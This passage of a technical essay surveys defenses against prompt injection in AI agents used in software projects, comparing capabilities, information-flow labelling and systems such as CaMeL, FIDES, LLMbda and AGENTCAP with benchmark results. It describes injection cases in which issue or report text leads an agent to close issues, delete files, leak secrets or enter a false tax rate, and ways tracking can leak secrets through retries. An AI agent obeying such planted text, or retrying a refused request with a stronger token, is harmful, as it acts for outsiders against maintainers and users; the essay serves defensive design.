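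Hardy proposed that the customer pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. Whoever chose a file would then also supply the right to write to it, so the compiler could not use the wrong one of its two authorities.

Miller and colleagues explain why access lists are worse than capabilities at preventing confused deputies. An access list is stored with a resource and names the users who may use it. Programs refer to the resource separately, usually by a name that carries no rights. A deputy may then wrongly combine a name from one party with a right from another. A capability avoids this because a single reference both identifies the resource and grants the right to use it. They call this property "No Designation Without Authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

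Access lists also need updating whenever the users or programs they name change. Programs start and stop constantly, so in practice the lists name user accounts, and every program running under an account gets the same rights. This is why a syntax-highlighting extension can read a developer's SSH keys.

Many toolchain credentials are more like keys than like access lists or true capabilities. The table simplifies the paper's comparison.

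| | Access list | Key | Object capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a resource also convey the right to use it? | No | No | Yes |
| Must a program choose which right it uses? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can each running program have its own rights? | Not in practice | Yes | Yes |
| Does passing on a right require existing access to the recipient? | Not specified | No | Yes |

Keys are an improvement, but Miller and colleagues warn that a program can still become confused if it tries every key it holds until one works. An agent makes the same mistake when it retries a refused request with a more powerful token.

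Suppose the price library uses an AI agent in CI to answer bug reports, and someone opens issue 812. The job's GitHub token covers the whole repository, so a small program outside the agent keeps the token and gives the agent a capability to post one comment on issue 812. The agent's tool accepts the text of a comment but has no field for a repository or an issue number. If the bug report contains instructions to close another issue or change a file, the agent cannot request either action. As in the two-job design for labelling issues, the issue number must come from GitHub, not from the model.

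Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes something similar for A2A, a protocol that lets agents work together. An agent would request rights for each task instead of collecting all the rights of every service it connects to. In the example, an agent summarising quarterly reports gets permission to read one folder for five minutes. If a report contains an instruction to delete files and the agent tries to follow it, the server refuses the deletion. The agent could also pass a weaker version of its right to a helper, such as access to a single report.

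An owner can revoke such a right. Miller and colleagues describe a forwarder, which passes requests to the real resource until the owner switches it off. The small program in the price library's workflow could work this way and stop accepting comments when the job ends.

### What capabilities do not stop

The agent can still post a bad comment on issue 812. An outsider might get it to recommend a malicious package, and readers would see the advice under the project's name. The agent would be using the right capability to post text that an outsider had influenced.

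Rajani and colleagues gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks. It covers a set of memory locations that an attacker wants to change. Suppose the attacker runs some code *c*, the deputy then does its work, and a location *r* ends up with the value *v*. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every *c* and every such *r*, at least one of these conditions holds:

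1. Whatever other code the attacker runs instead of *c*, *r* still ends up with *v*.
2. The attacker can write some code that puts *v* into *r* using only the attacker's own rights.

In the first case the attacker has no influence over *r*, and in the second the attacker has no need of a deputy.

This is weaker than information-flow integrity, which requires that data an outsider can change never affect protected data. Every program with that property is free from confused-deputy attacks, but the reverse is not true. The paper's counterexample is a program that copies an untrusted value into a protected location with no attacker involved. There is no attack, but the program breaks integrity because a different starting value would give a different result.

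Under either rule, the compiler's bills would be a problem because they depend on the customer's source code. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer endorse a piece of code to mark the outsider's influence there as intentional. The definition then ignores that influence, though someone still has to decide which influence is acceptable.

Capabilities stop the attack on a simplified version of the compiler, because the attacker cannot obtain a reference to the protected file. They don't stop what the paper calls a value attack. Suppose a deputy always writes to the same protected location but copies the value from a place the attacker can change. The attacker can then choose what is written without a reference to the protected location. In another example, the attacker controls only a yes-or-no value, which determines which of two numbers the deputy writes.

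A toolchain could have the same weakness. Suppose an agent may change only one number in the price library, the sales-tax rate for a single country. If a stranger opens an issue falsely claiming that the rate has fallen and the agent enters the new figure, shops that install the next release will charge the wrong tax. The capability prevents the agent from changing any other line of the library, but it doesn't ensure that the tax rate is correct. Similarly, TanStack's release job would have published the poisoned files even if its only right had been to publish TanStack's own packages.

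The shops in the tax example lose money whether or not it counts as a confused deputy. It doesn't count under Karp's test, because the stranger chose the number and not the resource, but it does under Rajani and colleagues' definition. The disagreement over whether capabilities solve the problem is therefore partly about what counts as a confused deputy.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent all confused-deputy attacks if trusted code never holds a right to anything the attacker wants to change. They concede that this restriction makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. A release job could not publish under it.

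The paper's alternative is to track provenance, which here means labeling every value with the least trusted source that influenced it. The system checks the label before each write to a protected location. Tracking direct copies catches the value attack, but catching the yes-or-no attack also requires tracking which data determined the program's path. With both kinds of tracking, the system prevents every attack covered by the definition, but it adds extra work and blocks some harmless programs.

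### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies this idea to AI agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes it as a refinement of a two-model design. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data but can only return values. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program.

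Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to summarise issue 812 and email the summary to a colleague, Dana. A system like CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the maintainer's request. It writes a short program that fetches the issue, has it summarised, looks up Dana's address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source. The issue's text gets an untrusted label, and the address from the maintainer's contacts gets a trusted one.
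3. The quarantined model reads the issue and returns a summary, which keeps the untrusted label.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, for example that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source.

If the issue contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it by writing a strange summary. The model cannot add a step to the program or change the recipient, but the summary can still mislead Dana because it depends on what the stranger wrote.

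*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts a corrupted value as a successful injection even when the plan stays the same. It also suggests judging leaks from such agents by whether an injection reveals more than a genuine request would. If an agent answers meeting requests, for example, anyone can learn something about the user's free time by sending one. This test resembles the second condition in Rajani and colleagues' definition, which excludes anything the attacker could have done without the deputy.

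Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, one of the simulators in the GitInject comparison. Turning on the policy checks halved the share of tasks CaMeL completed.

They also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL can raise a variable's secrecy label when a program changes the variable, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. A second leak came from an ordinary retry loop around the interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

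Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language with mathematical proofs written in Lean, which checks every step by computer. The proofs cover both the design and the program that calls the model. With its checks on, LLMbda's agent did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs still depend on someone labelling the sources correctly and endorsing only influence that is safe.

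### What FIDES could and could not do

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed published breakdown of these drawbacks. It describes Microsoft's FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and David may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

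When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can, without reading the contents itself, tell a tool to send them. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't fix the whole program in advance, so the model can choose the next step after seeing trusted results. If the model opens a variable with untrusted contents, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks most actions that have serious consequences.

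An ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the injected attacks in AgentDojo when policy checks were off. With the checks on, neither it nor FIDES carried out any attacks that Costa and colleagues judged to be real. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
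| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four groups, the ordinary agent completed 84 per cent of tasks without checks and 42 per cent with them. FIDES completed about 50 per cent, so security still reduced the completion rate, but by less. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completing 68 per cent of the travel tasks because o1 was better at using the variables. Both models are old, so a current model would probably do better still.

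A better model cannot recover all the lost tasks, because the policy rules some of them out. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy should prevent when the file is untrusted. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. Data-dependent tasks make up 5 per cent of the office tasks but about 43 per cent of those in banking and Slack.

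Costa and colleagues describe a partial solution in FIDES but did not include it in these tests. An isolated model can read the untrusted text and return only a yes or no, for example on whether an email asks for a meeting. A one-bit answer leaves little room to pass on an injected instruction, but the instruction could still change the answer. If the question is whether to merge a stranger's change, the stranger could get it merged by making the model answer yes.

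### Later systems

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) consider narrow capabilities insufficient on their own, so *AGENTCAP* combines them with a check on where values came from. In their banking example, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. Before issuing it, *AGENTCAP* checks that the recipient doesn't come solely from untrusted text. An agent can pass a capability to a helper but cannot extend its lifetime or number of uses.

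In the AgentDojo and InjecAgent simulators, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 agents using AGENTCAP. Under attack, their task completion rate was at most 4.18 percentage points lower than that of agents without it. FIDES had a much larger loss, but the policies and models differ, and each test ran only once. Someone also has to write a policy for each application, and AGENTCAP cannot correct a policy that trusts the wrong source.

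AGENTCAP also lowers an agent's trust score each time it refuses one of the agent's requests. By default, the agent loses its right to write after two refusals and all its rights after three. This limits an attacker who keeps probing, but a stranger might be able to disable a project's agent by provoking three refusals.

The source of free text is harder to track than the source of an account number. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that language models paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so a search for the original words may miss an outsider's influence. FIDES avoids this problem by treating everything a model writes as no more trustworthy than the least trusted thing it read, which is safer than searching for the original words but blocks more legitimate work.

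An agent can also leak data while doing only what the user asked. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. The agent does both, but the report contains sensitive data the teammate should not see. A check on the requested operation would allow the email, but a label on the data specifying who may read it could stop it.

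Two other systems deal with data and authority that outlast a single request. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels on stored data, so that text from a stranger doesn't become trusted when the agent uses it in a later task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) addresses agents that pass work to other agents, including when a helper agent still holds a working token after the user cancels the task.

### Use in coding tools

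The tests of FIDES and LLMbda did not include software development, and in the GitInject comparison AgentDojo missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub. AgentDojo results are therefore weak evidence of how these designs would perform in a real repository.

A fixed plan also suits coding poorly, because an agent that fixes a bug has to read the report, run the tests and choose its next step from the error messages. Much of this text may come from outsiders, including people who wrote the project's dependencies. An agent that could never act on outsiders' text could fix very few bugs.

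Simple versions of the idea already work for narrower jobs. The two-job design for labelling issues fixes the steps in advance, and Anthropic's GitHub action takes the project's tool settings from the owner's branch.

For larger tasks, a project could let an agent read and edit freely in an isolated copy of the repository that holds no secrets, then treat everything the agent produced as untrusted. The project would check the data's origin only when a change was about to reach the main branch or a package registry. If outsiders had influenced the code, a reviewer would decide whether to endorse the change.
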